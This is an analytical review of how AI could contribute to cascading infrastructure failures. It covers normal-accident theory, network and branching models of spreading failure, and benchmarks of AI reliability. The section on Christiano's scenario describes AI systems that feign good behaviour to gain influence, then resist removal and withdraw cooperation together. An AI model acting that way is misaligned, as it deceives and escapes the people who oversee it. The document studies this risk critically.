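They also add two properties to Perrow's list. AI is easily available, so faults can start in far more places than with nuclear reactors, which few organisations can build. It is also incomplete, meaning it works only up to some level of accuracy and may do worse in unfamiliar conditions. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 percent of the time, and concede that the answer depends on what happens the other 20 percent of the time.

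Bianchi and colleagues thought a normal accident involving AI would eventually happen, but they didn't expect fatal risks soon. They proposed loosening the coupling, for instance by making a self-driving car's language model ask for confirmation before it operates the car. This would help with a change of route but would be useless for emergency braking, where the pause could cause the crash.

### Christiano's cascade of automation failures

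Perrow wrote about single plants and industries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines a failure that spreads through a whole society. The relevant part of the scenario runs roughly as follows:

1. Training produces some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well because good behaviour earns them more responsibility.
2. Society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
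3. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a local shock, and a few automated systems go wrong.
4. Their failures make conditions stranger for other systems, which then fail too. Frightened people make mistakes of their own.
5. Powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people cannot get rid of them.

The fourth step can happen without an AI that has its own aims. A model learns from examples, and it usually becomes less accurate when conditions differ from them. Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand was trained on ten years in which the trains ran and the phones worked. If a storm stops both, people stay at home and the forecast is wrong. The grid operator, relying on that forecast, might then make a mistake that cuts power to a warehouse whose stock-ordering AI was never trained on a day without sales data.

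This chain of failures is plausible, but it can be stopped at each step. A forecasting system that detects unfamiliar conditions can switch to a simple rule, such as assuming that demand will match yesterday's. The warehouse manager can order by telephone. The cascade continues only if enough systems fail in ways that harm other systems, and do so faster than people disconnect them.

The second step is still some way off, judging by the surveys of banks and the FAA's cautious use of SMART, but it could arrive without much warning. Christiano suggests that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson suggests instead that systems that learn by trial and error would fail publicly many times, and the resulting mistrust would slow their adoption.

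AI with its own aims is part of the first and last steps, and it also affects the steps between them. Once influence-seeking systems no longer needed human approval, they would have a reason to stop cooperating at the same time. Christiano says this differs from a normal accident mainly because it leaves behind capable systems that resist removal.

Without that assumption, the scenario is a severe automation accident. It could still kill many people, but the main reason to expect permanent damage is gone. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two obstacles to undoing automation on a vast scale: people would have no other options, and the system could stop them. Only the second requires AI that resists. The first would make a long outage very dangerous, because nobody could run the services by hand. But software that is only broken wouldn't resist repair, so engineers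 could reload last month's version and restart it, provided they still had power, working communications and people who knew how. The non-hostile version of the argument therefore depends heavily on how long a restart takes.

Christiano did not present the scenario as a forecast. He wrote in the post that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and in the comments that he expects people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

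### The accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a slower route to catastrophe, in which society gradually weakens until even a modest shock could make it collapse. Its author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, calls this the "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe directly.

The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and previously minor errors in AI systems spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too distrusted and divided to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

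The trigger in this story, a coordinated attack that leaves billions of people without electricity, is large enough to be a disaster even in a healthy society, so the story can't show how much the accumulated harms contributed. Because the attack is deliberate, it also falls outside the argument about ordinary unreliability. A better illustration would use a trigger that societies now routinely survive, such as a three-day regional blackout, and explain why the society of 2040 could not survive it.

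Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and AI-related disruptions remove three points a month. If repairs restore all three, the harm doesn't accumulate. If they restore only two, resilience falls to 40 after five years. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes the overall trend is downward. But a bad outage often leads a utility to buy generators and retrain staff, which may leave it stronger than before.

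Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the disruption that spread worldwide during COVID-19. The pandemic supports her claim that disruption can spread widely, but it is weak evidence for irreversible collapse, because power and water kept running in most places and economies recovered.

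Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulation, but acknowledges that researchers still need to model the feedback and check their models against historical data. Until they do, the hypothesis has the same problem as Perrow's theory, because a society that hasn't collapsed may be either resilient or weakening unnoticed.

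The milder part of the hypothesis, that AI could make ordinary failures harder to handle, is easier to believe. A burst water main will take longer to repair and make more people ill if the utility has let its experienced staff go and residents no longer trust its warnings. AI could contribute to the loss of both staff and trust without anyone intending harm.

### From a mechanism to a frequency

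A good scenario can show that something is possible and which links engineers should check, but not how often it would happen. In the grid example, suppose that the forecast is faulty on one day in 100 and that reserves are dangerously low on one day in 100. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 27 years. But heat can both damage sensors and use up reserves. If half of the faulty forecasts fall on days with low reserves, the two coincide about once every 200 days. The scenario is the same in both cases, so only records of forecasts and reserves could show which rate is correct.

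The size of the accident is equally uncertain. The same four steps could waste some money on a single afternoon or black out a region, depending on how much load the AI systems control and how the grid connects to its neighbours. Mathematical network models can calculate how far a failure would spread under stated assumptions, but applying them to a particular grid requires measurements of those connections.

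## Mathematical models of spreading failure

One fault could disable many AI systems by three main routes, and each has a standard mathematical model. In a common-cause model, a shared flaw disables the systems together. In a branching model, each failure triggers others. In an interdependent-network model, two networks depend on each other, so damage passes back and forth between them. All three models are easy to use, and to misuse, because each produces a result from only one or two numbers.

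### Shared causes

Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails that day is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. The chance that ten fail on the same day is about 1.6 × 10^-17, or about once every 170 trillion years.

Reliability engineers describe shared causes with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a part's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. If β is 5 percent, each system still fails on one day in 1,000, but the daily probability of an event that stops all 100 is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or about once in 20,000 days (55 years).

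Everyday records would barely show the difference. At least one system would now fail on 9.1 percent of days instead of 9.5 percent. An operator would have an 83 percent chance of going ten years without seeing the shared failure, so ten years without one is weak evidence that β is low.

A β of 5 percent is typical for well-designed backup equipment. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a usual range of 1 to 10 percent, with higher values for parts that share their design, environment or maintenance. For the 100 systems, a β of 1 percent means a total failure once in 274 years, and a β of 10 percent means one every 27 years. A hundred copies of one AI model have more in common than a hundred pumps from one factory, so their β could be well above 10 percent.

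β for a pair of systems doesn't reveal how many would fail at once. Suppose instead that a shock arrives every 50 days on average, that each system has a 5 percent chance of failing in it, and that the systems never fail otherwise. Each system still fails about once in 1,000 days, and any two still share 5 percent of their failures. But all 100 practically never fail together, while ten or more do so about once in five years. Lagos and Ávila found similar gaps in larger calculations. For 30 parts with a pairwise β of 50 percent, the average number lost at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. Tests that compare AI models two at a time therefore can't settle how large a joint failure would be.

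A common defence is to run several models and act on the majority answer. If three models each err 1 percent of the time, independently, at least two err together in about 0.03 percent of cases. If 5 percent of each model's errors are common to all three (a β of 5 percent), the figure rises to about 0.08 percent, still far better than one model alone. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied three language models that read hazard codes from a European chemicals database. Voting protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one. The voting step can also fail, and if it did so 5 percent of the time, the group would lose most of its advantage over the second-best model.

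The shared fraction was assumed rather than measured, but trying five values from zero to 100 percent made little difference. In the formula, a shared cause can't produce more errors than the best model makes, and the best model made none in 90 runs.

Using different models doesn't help if the fault is in evidence they all rely on. In a simulation in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a flaw in shared evidence caused a two-out-of-three vote to approve an unsafe action 97.3 percent of the time. Changing only the model labels left the figure at 96.8 percent, but giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence cut it to 6.7 percent. The shared flaw was built into the simulation, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often it occurs.

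*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* gives a formula for the worst losses of a fleet of agents that share a model. As the fleet grows, the average loss per agent in the worst cases approaches a floor of Mp/(1 − τ), plus the ordinary independent losses. M is the loss per agent in a shared shock, p is the probability of the shock, and 1 − τ is the fraction of cases that count as worst. Suppose a shock costs $1 million per agent and strikes on one day in 1,000. The average cost per agent is $1,000 a day over all days, but $100,000 a day over the worst 1 percent of days.

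Using more than one model helps. If the 100 systems ran on two unrelated models, 50 on each, a shared failure would stop 50 systems instead of 100. Because either model could fail, shared failures would happen about once every 27 years instead of every 55. The average loss would be the same, but society can usually cope better with two half-sized failures than with one that leaves nothing working.

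### Failures that trigger failures

In a branching model, one failure starts the process, and each failure triggers r others on average. The expected number of failures is r in the next generation, r² in the one after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

The table assumes that the number of further failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent random events with a fixed average rate.

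| r | Expected total failures | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance of a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 2 in 100 billion | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0 |
| 1 | No finite average | 8% | 0 |
| 1.2 | No finite average | 32% | 31% |

When each failure triggers more than one other on average (r > 1), a cascade can grow without limit, but it often dies out early by chance. At r = 1.2, about 30 percent of initial failures trigger nothing. A cascade dies out only if every failure triggered by the first one starts a cascade that also dies out, which leads to the equation S = 1 − e^(−rS), where S is the probability of a runaway cascade. For r = 1.2, S is about 0.31. In a real system, a runaway cascade would continue until it began to run short of systems to disable.

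When r is near 1, each failure causes about one more on average, so whether a cascade stops after two failures or two thousand depends on chance. At exactly 1, the probability of a cascade with n failures falls in proportion to n^(−3/2), and the chance of at least n failures is about 0.8/√n. About 8 percent of cascades reach 100 failures and 0.8 percent reach 10,000, so a cascade 100 times larger is only ten times rarer. This heavy tail, as statisticians call it, makes past experience a poor guide, because the next large cascade may be far worse than any on record. Small changes in r also matter, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade ten times larger.

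*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* applies the same equation to a large fleet of randomly linked AI agents. If each agent connects to 12 others and has a 10 percent chance of passing a fault to each, r is 1.2. A major outbreak then reaches about 31 percent of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups caps the damage from a single starting point at about 8 percent. The cap fails if faults start in all four groups at once, which a faulty update could cause.

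### The branching model and real power lines

Power line outages provide some of the best data for checking the branching model. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimated the model's parameters from a utility's records. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) then mapped how outages spread, using 14 years of data from a North American utility. It grouped outages less than an hour apart into the same cascade, and those no more than a minute apart into the same generation. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, of which 84 percent stopped after one generation.

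That suggests engineers contain ordinary faults well, but a cascade that spreads once is more likely to spread again. The study's counts imply that 16 percent of first generations led to another, compared with about 55 percent of later generations. Each lost line can weaken the network and make the next loss more likely. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) also reports that propagation increases as a cascade goes on. A model with a constant r, fitted to the many short cascades, would therefore underestimate how often long ones occur.

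However, the timing rule would count four lines knocked down by a storm at 20-minute intervals as a cascade, even if no line affected another. Some of the apparent spreading may therefore be common-cause failure. The same problem would arise with AI systems. If two agents failed a minute apart, one might have passed an error to the other, or both might have received the same bad data.

### Two networks that need each other

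*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) studies networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The computers need electricity from the power stations, which need the computers to control them. In the simplest version of the model, every node (a power station or a computer) depends on exactly one node in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

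Suppose some power stations fail at random:

1. The computers that depend on them fail.
2. Stations cut off from the main cluster of the grid also stop, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of computers breaks up the communication network, and the computers outside its main cluster stop.
4. Their power stations stop, which breaks up the grid further. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

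For two large random networks with an average of k links per node, the pair survives only if at least 2.4554/k of the nodes survive the initial failure. A single network needs only 1/k. With four links per node, a single network therefore keeps a large working cluster until about 75 percent of its nodes are gone, but the pair collapses at about 39 percent. The equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give these figures:

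| Nodes removed at the start | One network alone: share still working | Coupled pair: share still working in each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

As the initial failure grows, the working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing. In the pair, about 31 percent of each network still works just before the threshold, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves nothing working.

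The collapse can slow down before it speeds up again, which could mislead operators into thinking it is ending. If 40 percent of nodes fail at the start, the working share falls to 53 percent, then 43, then 39. The decline then slows to about two points a round, with 30 percent of nodes still working after eight rounds, but seven rounds later none are. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) studies this slow phase.

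The model measures time in rounds of no set length, so it doesn't show whether people would have time to act. The collapse would take 15 seconds if each round took a second, but if each took a day, repair crews would have about two weeks and could run some stations by hand to stop the failures from spreading. The original model includes neither repair nor manual fallback, although the argument for catastrophe depends on both.

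Buldyrev and colleagues also found that heavily connected hubs, which make a single network sturdier against random failures, make a coupled pair more fragile. A hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. For example, a major substation might rely on one poorly connected server.

Physicists have since produced the abrupt collapse in a laboratory. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) describes an experiment with two layers of superconducting material, in which heat from a failing grain in one layer made grains in the other fail too. The experiment confirms that the mathematics can describe a physical system, but whether it applies to a power grid depends on how the grid's parts rely on each other.

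### Partial dependence

Few power stations would stop the moment a computer failed. Many have backup controls, and some data centres have generators. *Interdependent networks* (2010) shows that random networks decline gradually instead of collapsing abruptly if the coupling between them is weak enough. This result implies that a utility could use AI everywhere and still avoid an abrupt collapse if enough of its equipment could run without AI.

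*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines the effect of geography using lattices, in which each node links only to its immediate neighbours, like junctions in a street grid. When nodes in each of two lattices depend on randomly chosen nodes in the other, any amount of dependence makes the collapse abrupt. A single lattice fails after losing about 41 percent of its nodes, and a fully coupled pair after about 17 percent. Real power grids mostly link nearby places but also have long-distance lines, so they match neither lattices nor random networks. There is therefore no general answer to how much independent equipment is enough.

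### How much interconnection is best?

More connections between networks can also make them safer. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand. When a node reaches the number of grains it can hold, it drops them onto its neighbours, which may then overflow too.

One model joins two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varies the share of nodes with a link to the other network. As that share rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network fell by about 70 percent, but it rose again as more links were added. At first, each network mostly absorbed the other's excess load. With more links, load returned more easily to the network it came from, and large cascades crossed between the networks more often. Each new link also raised the amount of load the system could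 hold, which made the largest cascades even larger.

The optimum of 7.5 percent applies to one pair of identical artificial networks, so it is not a target for real grids. A network with less capacity than its neighbour does best with fewer links. The optimum also minimises only one kind of harm. Isolation is best for preventing the smallest cascades, and the largest cascades across both networks grow as links are added. A utility could therefore make its own customers safer while slightly increasing the danger to the whole region. Moving existing links instead of adding new ones barely enlarged the largest system-wide cascades, which suggests that most of the extra danger came from the added load.

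The sand model differs from Buldyrev and colleagues' interdependent-network model largely in what a link does. In the sand model, a link lets a neighbour take some of the strain. In the interdependent-network model, a link means that one node cannot work without another. AI could create either kind of link, and the number of connections alone doesn't show which kind they are. Two hospitals whose scheduling systems can send patients to each other have spare capacity in an emergency, but if both need the same scheduling system, its failure disrupts both.

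*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) points out that failures spread substantially differently in simple coupled-network models than in real power and communication networks. More dependence between the two can reduce the risk, for instance because better communication helps operators contain a fault. In the coupled networks that *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reviews, whether a node works depends on the state of nodes in the other network, so failures pass back and forth through these dependency links. If an AI controller crashed but left its plant on the last safe settings, the failure would not pass to the plant, so such a controller is much less dangerous than one whose crash stops the plant.

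### Electricity does not spread like a rumour

In many network models, a failure spreads from a node to its neighbours. In a power grid, physical laws determine where current flows, so when a line fails, its current may reroute along distant lines. In the utility data of Dobson and colleagues, 60 percent of the steps from one round of outages to the next went beyond the line that had failed and its immediate neighbours. Half covered more than 100 miles.

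In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated removing up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared a measure based only on the network's shape with the blackout size that a power-flow model predicted. For random failures, the correlation was 0.21, so the shape explained only about 4 percent of the variation in blackout size. Across all their simulations, including attacks, the correlation was 0.48.

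The error can make a grid look safer than it is. In the power-flow model, many disturbances that barely affected the connections produced very large blackouts. The size of the blackout also depended on which nodes failed. Losing ten random nodes blacked out 20 percent of demand on average, while losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent. The power-flow model is also a simplification, so these figures are not forecasts, but they are a good reason not to apply the 39 percent threshold to an actual grid or to assume that the true threshold must be higher.

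*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly concludes that applying the interdependent-network results to infrastructure requires evidence about actual dependencies and protections. The models measure failed nodes, not deaths, so a result of zero working nodes could mean a brief disruption or a famine, depending on how long the outage lasts.

### Models that include AI

Recent models have begun to include AI directly, though mostly outside infrastructure. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats errors among language-model agents like an infection. At each step, an agent with an error may pass it to the agents that read its output, and may also recover. While few agents have errors, their number is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ per step. Here β is the chance of adopting an error from another agent (not the beta factor), δ is the chance of recovery, and ρ measures how densely the agents connect.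 If each agent reads four others, ρ is 4, so with a β of 0.1 and a δ of 0.3, the number of agents with errors grows by 10 percent a step. If each agent reads only two others, the number shrinks by 10 percent a step. Fewer connections or better checking can therefore stop errors from spreading.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether measurements of single agents can predict how a group will behave. They fed false information into six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and hierarchies, and measured how much each agent's output changed. They combined these measurements along the links between agents to predict the group's response. The predictions ranked the conditions by vulnerability fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. However, the agents were answering quiz-like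 questions, and the scores measure how strongly a group reacts to a planted error, not how often it fails. The method could still be useful for infrastructure, because engineers could test the parts before a disaster happens.

AI can also dampen a disturbance. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) describes a simulated controller that changes how easily current flows along each line after a fault. On a simplified model of the British grid, it reduced frequency fluctuations by 53 percent on average. The simulations covered only the failure of single lines, and the researchers had not fully validated the controller with real dispatching systems. A fair estimate of AI's effect on blackouts would also need to include the controller's own mistakes, which the 53 percent figure does not measure.

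### What someone would have to measure

| Model | Numbers it needs for AI-run infrastructure | Closest existing measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Share of failures with a common source, and how many systems each one stops | Equipment in nuclear plants |
| Branching | Failures that each failure triggers, and whether that number rises during a cascade | Power lines; AI agents answering questions |
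| Interdependent networks | Services that stop when an AI system stops, and how many can run without it | Simulations and laboratory materials |

All three models also need to be compared with the time people take to notice a fault, switch to manual fallback and restart.

Nobody appears to have published these numbers for AI systems that run infrastructure. *SoK* lists the speed of AI-related cascades as an open research question. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses illustrative parameters and calls calibrating them to real deployments its central open problem. Laboratory work has begun on shared errors, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports strongly linked failures even between agents from different vendors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found correlated behaviour in simulated markets but did not test whether the risk persists as the number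 of agents grows.

The American nuclear industry shows what a serious effort to measure common-cause failures would look like. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses plant event reports and equipment failure records to estimate how often parts fail from a common cause. Its 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Pooling data from many plants lets analysts measure events that might never happen at a single plant.

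To copy this for AI, operators would have to report failures in a common format that includes each system's model and supplier. Even then, 15 years of data would be hard to use because language models change so often that old failure rates may not apply to new ones. Planted-fault tests like those of Yu and colleagues could supply some of the missing data if operators repeated them on a copy of the real system after each major update.

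## Tests of how reliable AI systems are, and what testing cannot show

Every model of spreading failure needs an estimate of how often a single system fails. For AI, that estimate usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Most benchmarks give only the share of tasks the system gets right, which leaves out much of what a power grid operator would want to know.

Suppose two billing programs each get 99 percent of bills right. The first makes its mistakes at random, so a company that runs it twice and compares the results will catch nearly all of them. The second gets the bill wrong for every joint account, which is 1 percent of all accounts, and running it twice produces the same wrong bill. Testers will miss this fault if they never try a joint account, though a single one would reveal it.

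Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts:

| Part | What it means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same task gives the same result | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Small changes and faults don't ruin the result | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time |
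| Predictability | The agent is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong | Asked it to rate its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Errors do limited harm | Had a language model grade broken rules by severity |

Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan." Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that deleted the customer database on one day in a hundred and did no harm on the others would still have a very good average.

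### How errors compound

Most useful work takes more than one step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success and any error ruins the task, an agent will complete a 20-step task 82 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will do so only 36 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of these tasks, it would need to get 99.95 percent of steps right.

These figures assume that nobody corrects a mistake. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them, the success rate of each step rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, and the agent completes 20 steps about 90 percent of the time. Agents that write software correct many of their own errors by running the program and reading the error message. An agent that completes half of its 500-step tasks makes a fatal, uncorrected error in only about one step in 700, but it probably makes many more mistakes and fixes most of them.

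An AI agent running infrastructure often has less chance to correct a mistake than one writing software. A coding agent can run a failed program again, but an agent that opens the wrong valve may flood a pump room before any check detects the mistake. Experience with software agents is therefore most relevant to infrastructure where operators can test an action before it takes effect.

### How long a task AI can finish

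METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve that relates a task's length to a model's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

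*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, but a model with a 27-hour horizon by definition fails about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

At higher success rates the horizon is much shorter. METR's results for GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, summarised, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The two published points do determine a curve of the kind METR uses, so a rough extrapolation is possible:

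| Success rate | GPT-5 | A model with a 27-hour horizon, if its curve has the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes (measured) | 27 hours (measured) |
| 80% | 25 minutes (measured) | About 5 hours |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

The bottom row could be badly wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, which a smooth curve doesn't capture. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that errors in timing the human workers could also make the measured horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours might really be 12 or 62. The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 percent in every version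 of the analysis.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, a 99 percent horizon of six minutes would become about an hour within a year. The date of the evidence therefore matters in any argument that AI is too unreliable for some job.

A model with a 50 percent success rate overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew which tasks the model always completed could rely on it for those.

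### Real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, since they have clear instructions and a computer can check the answer. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform in the company's own research, where tasks are messier. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

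*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Its ratios imply that the time horizon for real work at 80 percent success was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The research group Epoch AI got a similar but less precise result when it tested six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard the group expects of an employee.

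None of these tests involved running a waterworks or a grid. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, so a model's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how well it would manage a reservoir.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Long tasks test the upper limit of a model's ability, while *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tests the lower limit. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three slightly altered versions. Eighteen models each answered every question six times. From these answers the team calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out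 of 16.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96 to 98 percent on one try but averaged only 86 percent when they had to answer each question correctly 16 times out of 16. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its score would have fallen from 97.8 to about 70 percent. It fell only to 92.4 percent because its errors clustered on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, and asking again can help only with those.

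These results probably exaggerate how often the models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. Such mistakes would matter for a camera that watches a level crossing, but much less for software that receives numerical readings from a pressure gauge.

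Volunteers with pen and paper answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, even after the team had dropped those that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve. The best models were more accurate than the average volunteer. The team didn't ask volunteers the same question repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did worst on images, so a person checking an AI's work might catch errors that a second AI would miss.

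### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Recent models were better at judging their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but they were not much more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

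This finding is easy to misread because the researchers deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. An agent that improved from never succeeding to succeeding nine times in ten would become far more useful, but its score would drop from 1 to 0.64. The number of failures matters most to the people who depend on a service, and it can fall sharply while the reliability score stays flat.

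Newer models are also becoming more consistent on Kelly and colleagues' questions. GPT-6 Astra missed the 16-out-of-16 standard 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. For Claude Fable, the figure fell from 50.3 percent in version 5.1 to 26.3 percent in version 5.2. Both failure rates fell by about half, which is fast progress, at least on easy questions.

### What safety engineers demand

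Rabanser and colleagues cite an FAA target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite the strictest level in the main international standard for industrial safety equipment, IEC 61508. This level, called SIL 4, has two forms. Equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of the emergencies in which a plant needs it. Equipment that works continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. (Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as one in 100,000, which is the stricter end of the range for emergency equipment.)

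A benchmark score of 98 percent cannot be compared directly with the aviation target of one failure per billion hours, because the benchmark measures errors per question rather than per hour. Benchmarks also count every wrong answer, including harmless ones, whereas safety targets count only dangerous failures.

Converting an AI's error rate per decision into a rate of disasters per hour requires information about the equipment around the AI. Suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant makes a decision every five minutes, or 12 an hour. To cause less than one disaster in a billion hours, it could make at most one disastrous decision in 12 billion. No one would expect a language model to be that reliable. But if relief valves and other physical safeguards stopped all but one in a million of its errors from causing a disaster, the controller could make an error once in 12,000 decisions and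 the plant would still meet the target. Safeguards that good are hard to build, and they must not fail for the same reason as the controller.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a system runs for n hours without failing. If its true failure rate were r per hour, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure:

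| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure would raise the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7 billion hours for the last row.

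In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. They considered two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this still required too much testing. The other was to combine several separately written programs, but the reliability calculation then depends on the programs failing independently, which is also hard to establish.

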